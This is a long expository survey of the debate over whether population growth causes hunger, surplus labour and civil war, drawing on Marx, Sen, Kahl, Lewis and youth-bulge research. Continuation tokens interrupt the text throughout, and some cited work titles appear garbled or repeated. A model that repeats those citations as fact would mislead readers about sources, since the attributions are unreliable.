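Scarcity can worsen the second and third obstacles. Landowners defend their privileges harder when land is valuable, and a government facing a poor harvest buys fertiliser now and puts off research into better crops. Barbier and Homer-Dixon therefore argued in *Resource Scarcity and Innovation* (1999) that bad institutions alone should not be blamed for slow innovation in poor countries.

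This is a serious reply because the optimists' own arguments depend on conditions that may be missing where the pressure is greatest. Boserup's farmers need secure land, and Simon's inventors need working markets. But Homer-Dixon acknowledged that he had no measure of ingenuity. Without one, it is hard to identify a gap before a society has failed to adapt, so the explanation risks becoming circular. Scarcity also does not always divide people. He cited Java, where villagers shared the burden of scarce cropland.

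### Whether invention keeps pace

The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism. Simon conceded that population growth is a burden in the short run, and Homer-Dixon conceded that scarcity can spur invention. They disagree about whether relief arrives in time, which Homer-Dixon described as a race between the need for ingenuity and its supply. The answer may depend on how fast the pressure builds up. *People vs. Malthus* (Urdal 2005) found weak evidence that countries short of potential cropland had fewer internal conflicts, but that the risk rose somewhat where land was scarce and the population was also growing fast.

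In *India*, Evenson used rural wages from 1956 to 1984 to measure more directly how far invention and investment kept up with population growth. A 10 per cent increase in rural labour by itself lowered real wages by about 2.8 per cent. But denser states also spent more on farm research and built more roads, and density made some technology and infrastructure more useful. These responses recovered about half of the loss in India as a whole and about 40 per cent in the north. With half of the loss recovered, a workforce growing by 2 per cent a year would still lower wages by about 7 per cent over 25 years if nothing else changed.

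New seeds, including the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution, raised labourers' incomes. Evenson calculated that a 1 per cent rise in productivity across all regions more than offset 1 per cent population growth. But much farm technology suits a particular soil and climate, so a district cannot simply adopt it as Belgium adopts foreign inventions. When only some regions improved, others could lose, because productivity gains in distant districts tended to lower local wages.

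The results only partly support Boserup. Population density had almost no effect on the area that farmers irrigated or cropped, although these figures would not count a second crop on the same field. Density also did not explain most of the investment in research, roads and other improvements, much of which came from government planning.

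## The case that governments and distribution decide the outcome

In India, government planning did more than crowding to determine which districts got roads and farm research. Some writers argue that hunger, unemployment and war likewise depend less on the number of people and the size of the harvest than on who owns the land, who earns a wage and who controls the government. Some deny that population growth matters much. Others accept that it adds to the danger but argue that politics determines whether people fight.

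### Marx's reserve army

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that every economic system has its own law of population. He thought that workers become surplus under capitalism because of how employers invest, not because labourers have too many children.

Employers spend part of their capital on wages and the rest on machines, buildings and materials. Competition pushes them to mechanise, so the share spent on wages falls. In Marx's example, the ratio of other spending to wages rises in steps from 1:1 to 7:1. If total capital grows from 100 to 400 over the same period, employers spend 50 on wages both at the start and at the end, so they can hire no more workers at the old wage than before.

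Marx called the unemployed and half-employed an "industrial reserve army". Employers hire from it in a boom and lay workers off into it in a slump, and competition from it holds down the pay of those in work. Marx therefore argued that wages depend on the size of the reserve rather than that of the population.

He also attacked the timing of Malthus's cycle, in which higher wages lead to more children and the extra workers later bring wages down. Malthus had written that new workers take 16 or 18 years to reach the market. The business cycle lasted about ten years, so the boom would be over before they arrived. When labourers left the English countryside for railways, factories and the army in the 1850s, farm wages rose by a shilling or two a week. Farmers bought machinery instead of waiting for a new generation of workers, and soon they again had more labourers than they needed.

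Marx's main test was Ireland, which lost about a third of its people to famine and emigration between 1841 and 1866. If overpopulation had caused Irish poverty, those who stayed should have prospered. Instead, he argued, landlords merged small farms and turned ploughland into pasture, which needs few workers, so rents rose while labourers were no better off. Official inspectors reported that money wages had risen by 50 to 60 per cent in twenty years. But the weekly cost of food and clothing had doubled in one workhouse's accounts, which would mean that real wages fell by about a quarter.

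One workhouse in two separate years is weak evidence for a whole country. The Irish case does show that landowners can remove jobs as fast as people leave. But if nobody had emigrated, the same change to pasture would have left even more people without work, so population also mattered. Charbit (2009) reports in *Capitalism and Population* that economists still dispute whether Marx proved that the reserve army grows independently of population. If population growth has independent causes, Marx did not refute Malthus. He also did not foresee how far industrial workers' living standards would rise.

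Marx said little about war in this argument, but he noted that Ireland supplied England with soldiers as well as grain and cattle. He also argued that landlords had created the Fenians by driving tenants off the land. The Fenians wanted to win Irish independence by force and found support among emigrants in America.

### Famine and entitlement in Bengal

The Indian economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about food. His *Poverty and Famines* (1981) explains starvation by a loss of "entitlement", meaning the food a person can obtain by growing it or by exchanging labour, goods or money for it. People can starve even when food is plentiful if their wages no longer buy enough of it.

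His best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. Japan had captured Burma the year before, cutting off Burmese rice. To deny supplies to an invader, British officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, which ruined many fishermen and boatmen. They also requisitioned rice for Calcutta, where up to a million people worked in war production.

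The rice prices in the table come from Cormac Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). The last column is an added illustration for a labourer who spends a constant 10 rupees a month on rice. A maund is about 37 kilograms.

| Time and place | Rupees per maund | Rice for 10 rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Calcutta, November 1942 | 10 | 37 kg |
| Calcutta, five months later | 20 | 19 kg |
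| Calcutta black market, late 1943 | 40 | 9 kg |
| Parts of east Bengal, late 1943 | 80 | 5 kg |

Sen argued that prices rose in Bengal mainly because the government printed money to pay for the war, and because traders and households then bought rice out of greed or panic. People whose incomes rose with the war economy could still afford food, but rural labourers could not. According to *Professor Sen's version*, by his critic Peter Bowbrick, Sen calculated that Bengal had at least 11 per cent more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine.

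Bowbrick rejects both the crop figures and the logic. In *Peter Bowbrick on Famine* he argues that no group could eat enough extra food to starve most of the population. Arithmetic supports him only in part. If a tenth of the people doubled their consumption while supply stayed the same, the others would lose about 11 per cent of their food on average, but if the whole loss fell on the poorest fifth, they would lose half of theirs.

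Ó Gráda's evidence is more damaging to Sen because it concerns the missing rice itself. Even in a normal year, Bengal grew only about a pound of rice a day for each adult man or the equivalent. In February 1943 a provincial minister estimated that the province had most recently produced 6.9 million tons and needed 9.3 million. Officials who believed hoarders had the rest searched the countryside in June and Calcutta in August, but found little surplus rice. In July the authorities brought 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering, but only 43 concerned rice. After the next harvest, prices fell less than one would expect if traders had been holding back large stocks.

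Even if the shortage was real, government decisions contributed to the famine. Under a plan drawn up in Delhi, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in a year, but it got 44,000 in the first seven months. Neighbouring Bihar had banned exports. The war cabinet in London at first offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Colombo for instructions. In September it refused to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. In a later book, quoted in *The causes of Bengal famine* (2015), Ó Gráda blames a "lack of political will to divert foodstuffs from the war effort" more than speculation.

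The evidence therefore supports both sides in part. Bengal had so little food to spare that a poor harvest was dangerous, as Malthus would have expected, but governments could have brought in more. The order of events matters most for the argument about war, since hunger did not start the war in Asia and the war did much to cause the hunger in Bengal.

Sen also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, where newspapers report hunger and voters can punish a government that ignores it. Ó Gráda cites research on Indian states after independence, which found that wider newspaper circulation and stronger electoral accountability led to more generous disaster relief. Bengal had an elected provincial government in 1943, but wartime censors delayed news of a cyclone that had devastated one district, and ministers in London did not answer to Bengali voters.

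### How governments turn scarcity into violence

Sen's theory explains who goes hungry but doesn't explain who fights. In *States, Scarcity, and Civil Strife in the Developing World* (2006), the political scientist Colin Kahl tried to explain when governments turn hardship into organised violence. The book's opening chapter, *Plight, Plunder, and Political Ecology*, starts from the objection that if poverty and injustice were enough to cause war, the poor would be at war constantly. A would-be rebel risks death and gives up wages, yet one extra fighter hardly changes the result, and those who stay at home share the benefits of victory. Most people therefore have good reason to let others fight.

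Kahl described two routes from population growth, environmental damage and unequal access to civil strife:

- **State failure.** Pressure on resources creates grievances and weakens the government at the same time. Once it can no longer keep order, groups arm to protect themselves. Their neighbours cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, so they arm too.
- **State exploitation.** Leaders who fear losing power use existing quarrels over land to set one group against another. The government may still be strong enough to stop the violence, but it prefers to encourage it.

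In the Senegal valley, Homer-Dixon's example of resource capture, the elite wanted the land itself, whereas leaders who follow Kahl's exploitation route may mainly want to stay in office, and the shortage of land helps them recruit supporters.

Kahl (1998) tested this idea on Kenya in *Population Growth, Environmental Degradation, and State-Sponsored Violence*. The population had grown very fast, and good farmland was scarce. President Daniel arap Moi ruled a one-party state and drew much of his support from his own Kalenjin people and smaller herding groups. These groups lived in the fertile Rift Valley alongside Kikuyu, Luo and Luhya farmers, whom Moi's side associated with the opposition.

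In 1991 Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, came under pressure to allow other parties, and he predicted that doing so would cause tribal violence. The clashes began that October, two months before parliament legalised opposition parties. Eyewitnesses gave Human Rights Watch very similar accounts of armed bands of "Kalenjin warriors" attacking the farms of other groups. Its report *Divide and Rule* (1993) found clear evidence that the government had helped to provoke the violence, and estimated that at least 1,500 people had died and 300,000 had lost their homes. In 1992 a parliamentary committee had already confirmed official involvement. The attacks could drive out likely opposition voters and free land for Moi's supporters.

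Kahl named "groupness" as one of two conditions that make such violence more likely. The Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave on Kenya defines it as how far people depend on separate ethnic, religious, family or class groups for their safety and income. Leaders can mobilise a whole community at once when groupness is high, but an appeal to one identity has less force when people belong to several overlapping groups, such as a mixed trade union and a mixed church.

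His other condition was "institutional inclusivity", meaning the extent to which many different groups can influence the government and restrain its leaders. In an exclusive state, a small circle can benefit from violence while the rest of society suffers the losses. Moi's Kenya had strong ethnic divisions, particularly in the countryside, and few limits on the president.

Farmland in Kenya was still scarce in 2002, yet that year's presidential election passed without comparable violence. Kahl (2008) attributed this to fair voting, close scrutiny and political leaders who accepted the process. Violence returned after the disputed election of December 2007. Human Rights Watch's *Ballots to Bullets* (2008) reported more than 1,000 dead and up to 500,000 displaced in two months.

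Some observers conclude from the calm elections of 2002 and 2013 that land did not cause the violence. An article in the development magazine D+C makes the good objection that this does not explain why ethnic propaganda works so well. Politics best explains why Kenyans fought in some election years and not in others, while old disputes over land help to explain why the Rift Valley suffered so badly. A handful of elections in one country is too little evidence to determine how much either contributed, and Kahl himself regarded population and environmental pressure as neither necessary nor sufficient for civil strife.

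Kahl's exploitation theory emphasises politics, but it also persuaded Homer-Dixon, a neo-Malthusian, to give scarcity a larger role in the Rwandan genocide. In *Review of Colin Kahl, States, Scarcity, and Civil Strife*, Homer-Dixon accepted that his own team had underrated scarcity there because it had largely missed the route to conflict that Kahl described.

### Wars paid for by oil and diamonds

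Economists such as Paul Collier and Indra de Soysa reversed the scarcity argument, arguing that rebels are more likely to fight where valuable resources are plentiful. A rebel group that seizes a diamond field can sell the stones, buy weapons and pay recruits. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a diamond discovery raises the rent that attackers can win even if the population does not grow.

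Mineral wealth may also weaken the state, an effect known as the resource curse. A government funded by oil revenue has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to bargain with them or answer to them. It can use the money to buy support and pay for repression. Oil exports also draw workers and investment away from other industries, which leaves the country exposed when the oil price falls.

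Kahl accepted much of this for minerals, which are valuable for their weight, concentrated in a few places and easy to sell. Fields and wells are different because rebels cannot carry them away. He added that diamonds are worth stealing only because they are scarce worldwide, and that a strong state should be able to protect its mines.

Collier's team measured resource abundance by the share of raw materials, such as crops and minerals, in a country's exports or income, but de Soysa pointed out that a high share could also mean that a country is poor, lives off its land and has too little to meet its people's needs. That interpretation is close to the neo-Malthusian claim. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi (2012) describe the research on abundance as very much contested in *Environmental changes and violent conflict*.

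### Whether population pressure weakens institutions

Neo-Malthusians reply that population pressure may itself weaken good institutions, as Jack Goldstone argued for agrarian empires and Homer-Dixon for poor countries whose costs rise as their revenue falls. Kahl adds in *Demographic change, natural resources and violence* that a government in this position has less to spend on police and soldiers just as crowded cities and newly settled hills become harder to control. Local strongmen who profit from scarce land may come to rival the state.

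Small differences between population growth and revenue growth add up over time. Suppose the population grows by 3 per cent a year and government revenue by 1.5 per cent. After 23 years, the population has nearly doubled and the government has about 29 per cent less to spend on each person.

Kahl also used an example against writers who blame land shortage on unequal ownership alone. Two districts each have 40 hectares and ten farmers, and a family needs at least 1 hectare. In one district every farmer has 4 hectares. In the other, two farmers own 60 per cent of the land and the remaining eight have 2 hectares each. If both populations grow by 3 per cent a year, the poor farmers in the unequal district are down to 1 hectare per family after about 23 years. In the equal district everybody reaches that point after about 47 years. Equal distribution delays the shortage by about a generation,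 which may be long enough for birth rates to fall or for factories to open, but it does not increase the amount of land.

Defenders of the political view can answer that many governments were corrupt, exclusive or weak before their populations grew. To find out which came first, researchers would need to compare countries that began with similar institutions but whose populations grew at different rates for outside reasons, such as the disease campaigns of the 1940s. If population pressure weakens institutions, the countries with faster population growth should develop lower revenue per head, more divided elites or less inclusive governments before violence begins. If institutions change for independent reasons, those countries should do no worse on these measures, and violence should follow political shocks such as rigged elections wherever leaders face few restraints.

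If population growth causes war by weakening governments, comparing countries whose institutions are equally strong today removes the effect researchers are looking for. They could then wrongly conclude that population growth has no influence on war.

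## Whether population growth creates surplus labour

Malthus, Simon and Marx disagreed about what happens to workers' pay and jobs as a population grows. England has the longest record for comparing their predictions, because estate and manor accounts list labourers' wages from the thirteenth century onwards.

### Wages before and after the Black Death

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed almost half of the population. Plague returned many times, and by 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300. Real wages, meaning what wages could buy, rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, conclude that the English economy had become no more productive between 1300 and 1630, since otherwise the same number of people would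 have earned more.

They estimated the effect of population on wages by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages at pre-plague levels. They estimated that wages rose by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in population. Compounded, that rate means halving the population raises wages by 62 per cent, while the square-root formula used earlier gives 41 per cent.

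The other part of the Malthusian trap, the response of population to income, was much weaker. Doubling real incomes added only about 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, so England needed more than a century to make up half of a loss from plague. A century after losing half its people, the country would have had at most about three-quarters of its old population, and wages would still have been more than a fifth higher than before the loss. Several generations could therefore live well before population growth brought wages back down.

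Productivity began to grow around 1600 and rose by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, yet real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, blamed capitalists for keeping the gains of early industry. Bouscasse and colleagues instead offer a Malthusian explanation, in which the population grew fast enough to cancel the gains to workers.

Economic historians disagree about how much workers gained from the plague, because most of the records give pay for a single day. To estimate yearly income, researchers have usually multiplied the day wage by 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object that the working year varied, citing estimates as low as 165 days for the Middle Ages and as high as 330 for the Industrial Revolution. If a labourer's day wage rose by 62 per cent while his working year shrank from 250 days to 165, he would earn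 only 7 per cent more a year.

Humphries and Weisdorf avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to men hired by the year between 1260 and 1850. In their series, the "golden age" after the plague is much less prosperous, and lasting growth in incomes begins in the late sixteenth century. One weakness of their method is that many of these men received board and lodging, which the researchers valued with a standard basket of goods because the accounts rarely gave a price. Another is that they had to assume workers could move freely between yearly and daily employment.

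The dispute matters here because a short working year could mean either that labourers chose leisure or that some of them were surplus. The historian John Hatcher found evidence that medieval labourers stopped work once they had earned the cash they wanted, but he also doubted that anyone could have found work on 250 days a year. The English record is therefore good evidence that more people meant lower daily pay, but poor evidence on whether it left them without work.

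### Better farming and denser populations

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, looked beyond England for the same pattern across the world. If Malthus was right, countries with better technology or more fertile land should have had more people by 1500, but not richer people. They used the time since each country's inhabitants took up farming as a stand-in for technology, because people who started farming earlier had longer to develop writing, metalworking and cities. The table gives their results for the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500.

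| A 1 per cent increase in | Effect on population density | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | +1.34 per cent | +0.16 per cent |
| Productivity of the land | +0.58 per cent | +0.04 per cent |

Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero. At these rates, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another would have had about two and a half times the population density but only 12 per cent more income.

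Some societies might have had an unknown advantage that led them both to farm early and to become populous. To rule this out, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals in each region that people could domesticate as an instrumental variable. The estimated effect of early farming on population density grew larger. They had too few countries to repeat the test for income, where their evidence is weaker. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had assumed that people lived near subsistence before industrialization, he would have built the result into the data. Maddison denied doing so, and the effects on income stayed small when Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more income data. With only 31 countries, though, they could have missed a moderate effect.

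### Lewis's model

In the Malthusian trap, people are poor but everyone works. Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954) dealt with countries where many people had little useful work to do, and named India, Egypt and Jamaica. Lewis excluded Britain and those parts of Africa where he saw an acute shortage of male labour.

Lewis divided such an economy into two sectors. In the subsistence sector, people work with little or no capital, on family farms or as porters, street traders and servants. He thought a dock could often lose half its porters and still move all its cargo. Custom also obliged the better-off to employ people they hardly needed, and in Barbados 16 per cent of the population was in domestic service. The capitalist sector consists of factories, mines, plantations and other businesses that use equipment to make a profit. They hire until the value of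 the output one more worker would add is less than the wage.

Suppose that five adults on a family farm grow 10 sacks of grain a year and share them equally. Each gets 2 sacks, even if the fifth adult adds nothing to the harvest. None of them will leave for a job that pays less than that, so a factory has to pay a little more, say 2.5 sacks, to persuade people to move. As long as more people want jobs at that wage than factories offer, owners can expand without raising it. They reinvest their profits in equipment, hire more people at the same wage, and make larger profits. Eventually, at what economists call the turning point, so many people have left family farms that labour becomes scarce and owners have to raise wages.

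Lewis's model does not require a fifth adult who adds nothing, although critics have often read it that way. Lewis wrote that this condition was not "of fundamental importance". If the fifth adult adds 1 sack, the family harvest falls to 9 when he leaves, but he still prefers a job at 2.5 sacks, and the factory still has more applicants than places. The model requires more applicants than jobs at the going wage, which is possible even if every applicant does useful work at home.

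If farm workers add to food output, that output falls as they leave for industry. Food then becomes more expensive as industry grows, and the same wage buys less. According to Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, the economists Gustav Ranis and John Fei therefore made central to their version of the model the assumption that an additional farm worker adds almost nothing to output.

In Lewis's model, labour came from population growth as well as from farmers, traders, servants and women who worked at home. Lewis thought that development would speed up population growth, because it lowers the death rate from about 40 per thousand to 12 well before birth rates fall. He rejected Marx's view that machines would keep adding to the reserve army of labour, because investment had in practice reduced it.

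The table below, added for illustration, shows how far population growth could delay the turning point. It starts with 1,000 workers, of whom 100 have jobs in the capitalist sector, and assumes that those jobs grow by 5 per cent a year. For simplicity, it shows the years until the sector has a job for every worker, though wages would start to rise sooner.

| Growth of the workforce | Years until there are jobs for all | Largest number in the subsistence sector |
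|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 900, at the start |
| 2 per cent a year | 79 | about 1,550, after 48 years |
| 3 per cent a year | 120 | about 6,300, after 94 years |

Modern industry grows equally fast in all three cases. Where the workforce grows, the number of people outside modern industry rises for two generations or more, although their share of the workforce falls from the first year.

Parts of the model have held up poorly. Lewis kept his two sectors apart by assuming that capitalists do not lend to peasants. Gollin points out that such lending should be profitable, since a little capital would raise peasants' output a great deal. Living standards have also risen substantially in most poor countries since 1954, which is hard to reconcile with a long period of constant wages. Gollin nevertheless thinks Lewis was right about the gap between the sectors. In many of the poorest countries,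 the average farm worker produces less than half as much as the average worker in other sectors. But these averages do not show how much farm output would fall if one more person left the farm.

### The influenza of 1918

The influenza pandemic in India offers a way to test how much farm output is lost when a large number of workers are taken off the land. It killed some 13 million people there, about 5 per cent of the population. Unlike ordinary influenza, which mainly kills the old, it killed a great many people of working age.

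In *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964), the American economist Theodore Schultz used the deaths from the 1918–19 influenza epidemic to argue that Indian farming had no surplus labour. He estimated that the farm workforce had shrunk by about 8 per cent. Farmers sowed nearly 4 per cent less land in 1919–20 than in 1916–17. Schultz reasoned that if that many workers had been surplus, the survivors would have sown as much as before.

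Amartya Sen replied in 1967 that an epidemic does not remove workers in the way the theory requires. In the example above, one of five adults leaves and the other four go on farming the family's land. But influenza might kill most of one household and nobody next door. The first family's fields would then lie empty until somebody took them over, even if the neighbours had a worker to spare. The disease was also deadliest where drought had already ruined the harvest, so missing workers may not have been the only reason farmers sowed less.

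In *Dynamics of a Malthusian Economy* (2016), Dave Donaldson and Daniel Keniston followed Indian districts for longer and found that survivors soon farmed the land the dead had left, with no fall in yields. This supports Sen's point about timing and is consistent with Lewis's example of a family in which four people can do the work of five by working harder. It does not prove that anyone had been idle, because the survivors may have given up other useful work to farm the extra land.

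Wage records from the period are patchy, but they also fit the idea of surplus labour on farms. In 1919–21 wages in a typical district were about 9 per cent higher than they would have been without the pandemic. Wages rose in industry, services and general labour, but there was no detectable change in farm wages. After the Black Death, by contrast, farm labourers' wages rose similarly to builders' wages.

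### Hiring away a quarter of the workers

Researchers can also remove workers from a village by offering them better jobs. For *Labor Rationing* (2021), Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani did this in 60 villages in Odisha, in eastern India, between 2014 and 2018. Casual jobs for men there last one to three days and are usually in or near their own village. The researchers advertised indoor manufacturing work that lasted two to four weeks, was within commuting distance and paid at least the usual daily wage. They recruited only men because women in the area were unwilling or unable to travel outside the village for work.

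They sorted the villages into 30 matched pairs. In one village of each pair, they hired up to 60 per cent of the men who signed up, on average 24 per cent of the village's casual male workers. In the other, they hired between one and five men. In both, they picked the men at random from those who had signed up. They then used survey data on 2,379 workers to compare the wages and employment of those who stayed behind.

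The researchers explain the test with ten men who want work in a village that has only five jobs. If four of the men leave, the village still has five jobs, so five of the remaining six have work and the wage need not change. If the five without jobs had been idle by choice, they would not have taken the vacated jobs at the same wage, and employers would have had to pay more or manage with fewer workers.

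The team ran the test at different times of year and grouped the months by how much paid work there was in the villages where they had hired almost nobody. They left out August and December, the busiest months for planting and harvesting, to avoid disrupting farm work.

| In the village, after 24 per cent of workers had left | Busier months | Lean months |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | up 5 per cent | no change |
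| Total paid work in the village | down 22 per cent | no change |

In lean months, the men who stayed behind took the vacated jobs, and their employment rate rose by 5.4 percentage points, or 38 per cent. Breza and colleagues conclude that at least a quarter of the labour supply was "rationed" in those months. These men wanted work and employers were willing to hire them at the going wage, but there were not enough jobs.

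Few of these men looked unemployed. Many were selling vegetables, collecting firewood or working on their own small plots. In lean months, self-employment fell by 24 per cent among men who had signed up but had not been hired, because they took paid work in the village instead. Across the village, men with small landholdings cut the time they spent on their own farms by 64 per cent. The questions used in Indian government surveys would have shown no change in unemployment.

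The busier months make this evidence much stronger, because wages then rose within a week. Employers raised pay quickly when workers became scarce, so the flat wages of the lean months do not mean that pay in these villages never changes. The extra employment also disappeared when the outside jobs ended, as would be expected if it had arisen because fewer people were competing for work. A public works scheme that India introduced district by district had similar effects. Where there was little other work, the scheme had no detectable effect on wages or private employment, but where labour was already scarce, wages rose and farm employment fell by almost 20 per cent.

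Seasonal changes in the need for farm labour may also explain part of the disagreement between Schultz and Lewis. A man with nothing to do in a lean month may be badly needed at planting. If he dies of influenza or takes a permanent job in Lewis's factory, his family loses his labour for the whole year. A workshop that ran only in lean months could employ him with almost no loss of farm output.

The experiment does not show that population growth created this surplus. The villages had the same number of inhabitants in busy months, when wages rose as soon as workers left. In lean months the demand for labour fell, but the wage did not fall far enough for employers to hire everyone. Population growth can still add to the surplus if the wage does not adjust. If a village offers 60 jobs at a fixed wage, 20 men are without work when the village has 80 men, and 40 when it has 100. But a village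 that has grown over twenty years, unlike one that has just gained 20 men, has more customers, more houses to build and perhaps more irrigation, and its wages may have had time to adjust.

To measure the effect of population growth, researchers would need to repeat the test in villages that grew at different rates for outside reasons. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest evidence is Evenson's work on rural wages in India, which covers pay over many years rather than how many people go without work.

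### Jobs and workers since 1950

Population growth alone does not appear to create mass unemployment. World population has more than tripled since 1950, from 2.5 billion to over 8 billion, but the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, put world unemployment at about 5 per cent in early 2026. Average living standards have also risen in most of the countries that Lewis would have called overpopulated.

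The low unemployment rate is weaker evidence against surplus labour than the higher living standards. People without savings or benefits cannot afford to stay unemployed, so they sell fruit or help on a relative's farm, and surveys count them as working. The effect of population growth on income has also varied with the land. After the campaigns against disease in the 1940s, population growth held back incomes more in places suited to wheat and rye than in places suited to rice and cassava, where extra labour can better make up for a shortage of land.

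Young people have the most trouble finding jobs. The ILO reported in January 2026 that 12.4 per cent of young people in the labour force were unemployed in 2025, and that about 260 million young people were not in work, education or training. In low-income countries, 28 per cent of young people were not in work, education or training.

The World Bank warned in 2025 that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries would reach working age over the next decade or so, while those economies were on course to create only about 400 million jobs. The difference of 800 million is closer to a forecast of how many will join Lewis's subsistence sector or remain outside the labour force than of how many will be unemployed. Some of them will stay in school or look after children, and many more will work for themselves or their families.

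Africa faces the largest increase in working-age population. The World Bank expects sub-Saharan Africa's to grow by more than 600 million by 2050, and only about a quarter of the region's new workers now find a waged job. Seventy years ago, Lewis thought that parts of Africa were short of male workers. Rapid population growth since then may well explain the change, but it does not always create surplus labour. The workforces of South Korea and Taiwan also grew rapidly after 1950, yet both economies reached Lewis's turning point within a few decades because the number of industrial jobs grew even faster.

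## Whether idle workers and large numbers of young men lead to war

Young people who cannot find paid work might make civil war more likely because they give up little by fighting or because they are angry. Paul Collier emphasised the first reason, the low opportunity cost of fighting. Other researchers argue that people rebel over grievances such as poverty, blocked careers or exclusion from politics.

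A large generation could matter for either reason. Its members compete for jobs, so they tend to earn less than people born in years with few births. A rebel leader then has more potential recruits and can pay each one less. The competition for jobs may also leave many of that generation frustrated.

The Norwegian political scientist Henrik Urdal compares the two explanations in *A Clash of Generations?* (2012), a paper for the United Nations. The table gives some predictions of each. The last row is not from his paper.

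| Change | If low earnings make people fight | If grievances make people fight |
|---|---|---|
| More graduates, but no more jobs for them | No more violence than before | More violence, because graduates are disappointed |
| Harsher repression | Less violence, because rebelling is riskier | More violence, because more people feel wronged |
| A lower world price for a crop | More violence where farmers grow it | More violence only if people blame the government or another group |

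Many people fit both explanations. An unemployed man whom the police have beaten has little to lose and a reason to fight.

### Countries with many young people

The best-known test of whether youth bulges lead to armed conflict is Urdal's 2006 article *A Clash of Generations?*, which covers 1950 to 2000. He found that the risk of a new armed conflict rose by more than 4 per cent for each percentage-point increase in the share of the adult population aged 15 to 24. When that share was above 35 per cent, as it was in 44 developing countries in 2000, the risk was about 150 per cent higher than when it was about 15 per cent, the typical level in rich countries.

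These are relative risks. If the rich country had a 2 per cent chance of a new conflict in a given year, the young country would have a 5 per cent chance and would stay at peace in most years. Urdal also found no level at which the risk jumps, which counts against fixed limits such as Heinsohn's 20 per cent.

Two prominent studies of civil war had found no effect of age structure, but they measured young people as a share of the whole population. Suppose two countries each have 100 million people, of whom 21 million are aged 15 to 24. One has 40 million children under 15 and the other has 20 million. Young people are 21 per cent of the population in both countries, but they are 35 per cent of those aged 15 and over in the first and 26 per cent in the second. Urdal prefers to measure young people as a share of adults because they compete with older adults, not with children, for jobs and positions.

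His results do not fully fit either explanation. If young people fight because they earn little, youth bulges should be most dangerous when the economy does badly. *The Devil in the Demographics* (Urdal 2004) reported that this combination could be explosive. In his 2006 results, which he later presented at the Wilson Center, the combination raised the risk of terrorism but had no significant effect on armed conflict. Youth bulges had the largest effect in the harshest autocracies, where young people have more to resent, and in the most democratic states, where they have more freedom to organise.

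The evidence on schooling is clearer. Barakat and Urdal studied 120 countries between 1970 and 2000 and found that large numbers of young men raised the risk of conflict more where few men had been to secondary school. They found no sign that a rapid expansion of secondary or higher education made conflict more likely. Both results favour the opportunity-cost explanation over the idea that disappointed graduates start rebellions. In mainly agricultural countries, however, schooling did not seem to make large youth populations more peaceful, perhaps because few jobs there required it.

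The effect of a youth bulge also depends on whether birth rates fall. In a study of 175 states, Urdal and Malmberg found that youth bulges were strongly linked to new conflicts where the number of children was still growing fast, but found no significant link where birth rates had dropped sharply. South Korea and Taiwan had many young workers during their decades of fastest economic growth, but those workers had fewer and fewer children to support.

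*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) tested whether age structure helps to predict political instability. The researchers compared each of 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars and the collapse of democracies, with three stable countries in the same region and year. Their model classified over 80 per cent of cases correctly using four facts about a country two years earlier: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether the state discriminated against a minority, and whether at least four of its neighbours were at war. When the researchers added two measures of the youth bulge to the model, neither was statistically significant.

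Type of government mattered most. The odds of civil war were about 28 times higher in partly democratic countries with bitterly divided factions than in full autocracies. Forecasters who already know these four facts gain little from also counting young people. Age structure may still have some influence, because infant mortality is usually high where birth rates are high and may therefore capture part of the effect of a young population.

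The model also gave many false alarms. In a test on the years 1995 to 2004, 18 of the 21 outbreaks happened in the 20% of countries it ranked most at risk, but that group also included 233 cases where a country stayed stable. A youth bulge is even less useful for predicting when an outbreak will happen, because it lasts for decades. Hvistendahl reported in *Young and Restless Can Be a Volatile Mix* (2011) that Jack Goldstone and other scholars had predicted trouble in the Arab world well before the uprisings of 2011. They could not have predicted the year from the region's age structure.

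### Droughts and the size of a generation

A country with many young people is usually also poor, and past wars may have changed its age structure. Flückiger and Ludwig (2017), in *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict*, therefore looked for an outside cause of differences in the number of young people, and used droughts in the year of birth as an instrumental variable for the size of each age group. Nearly all farming in sub-Saharan Africa depends on rain. When the rains fail, families eat less and spend less on health care, and more babies die. Fifteen years later, the country has slightly fewer teenagers than it otherwise would.

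They found that a 1 per cent increase in the number of people aged 15 to 19 raised a country's chance of being in a civil conflict by 2.3 percentage points, and its chance of entering a new one by 1.2 points. The numbers of people aged 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 had no detectable effect.

It makes sense that children aged 10 to 14 had no effect, but the result for people aged 20 to 24 is harder to explain. Ludwig (2013) argued in *Youth Bulge and Mid-Life Moderation*, an earlier paper on males only, that a large generation raises the risk of conflict when it first looks for work, because the labour market cannot absorb so many people at once. The risk then stays high until these men are too old to recruit, in their mid-forties. If so, an unusually large group aged 20 to 24 should also make conflict more likely.

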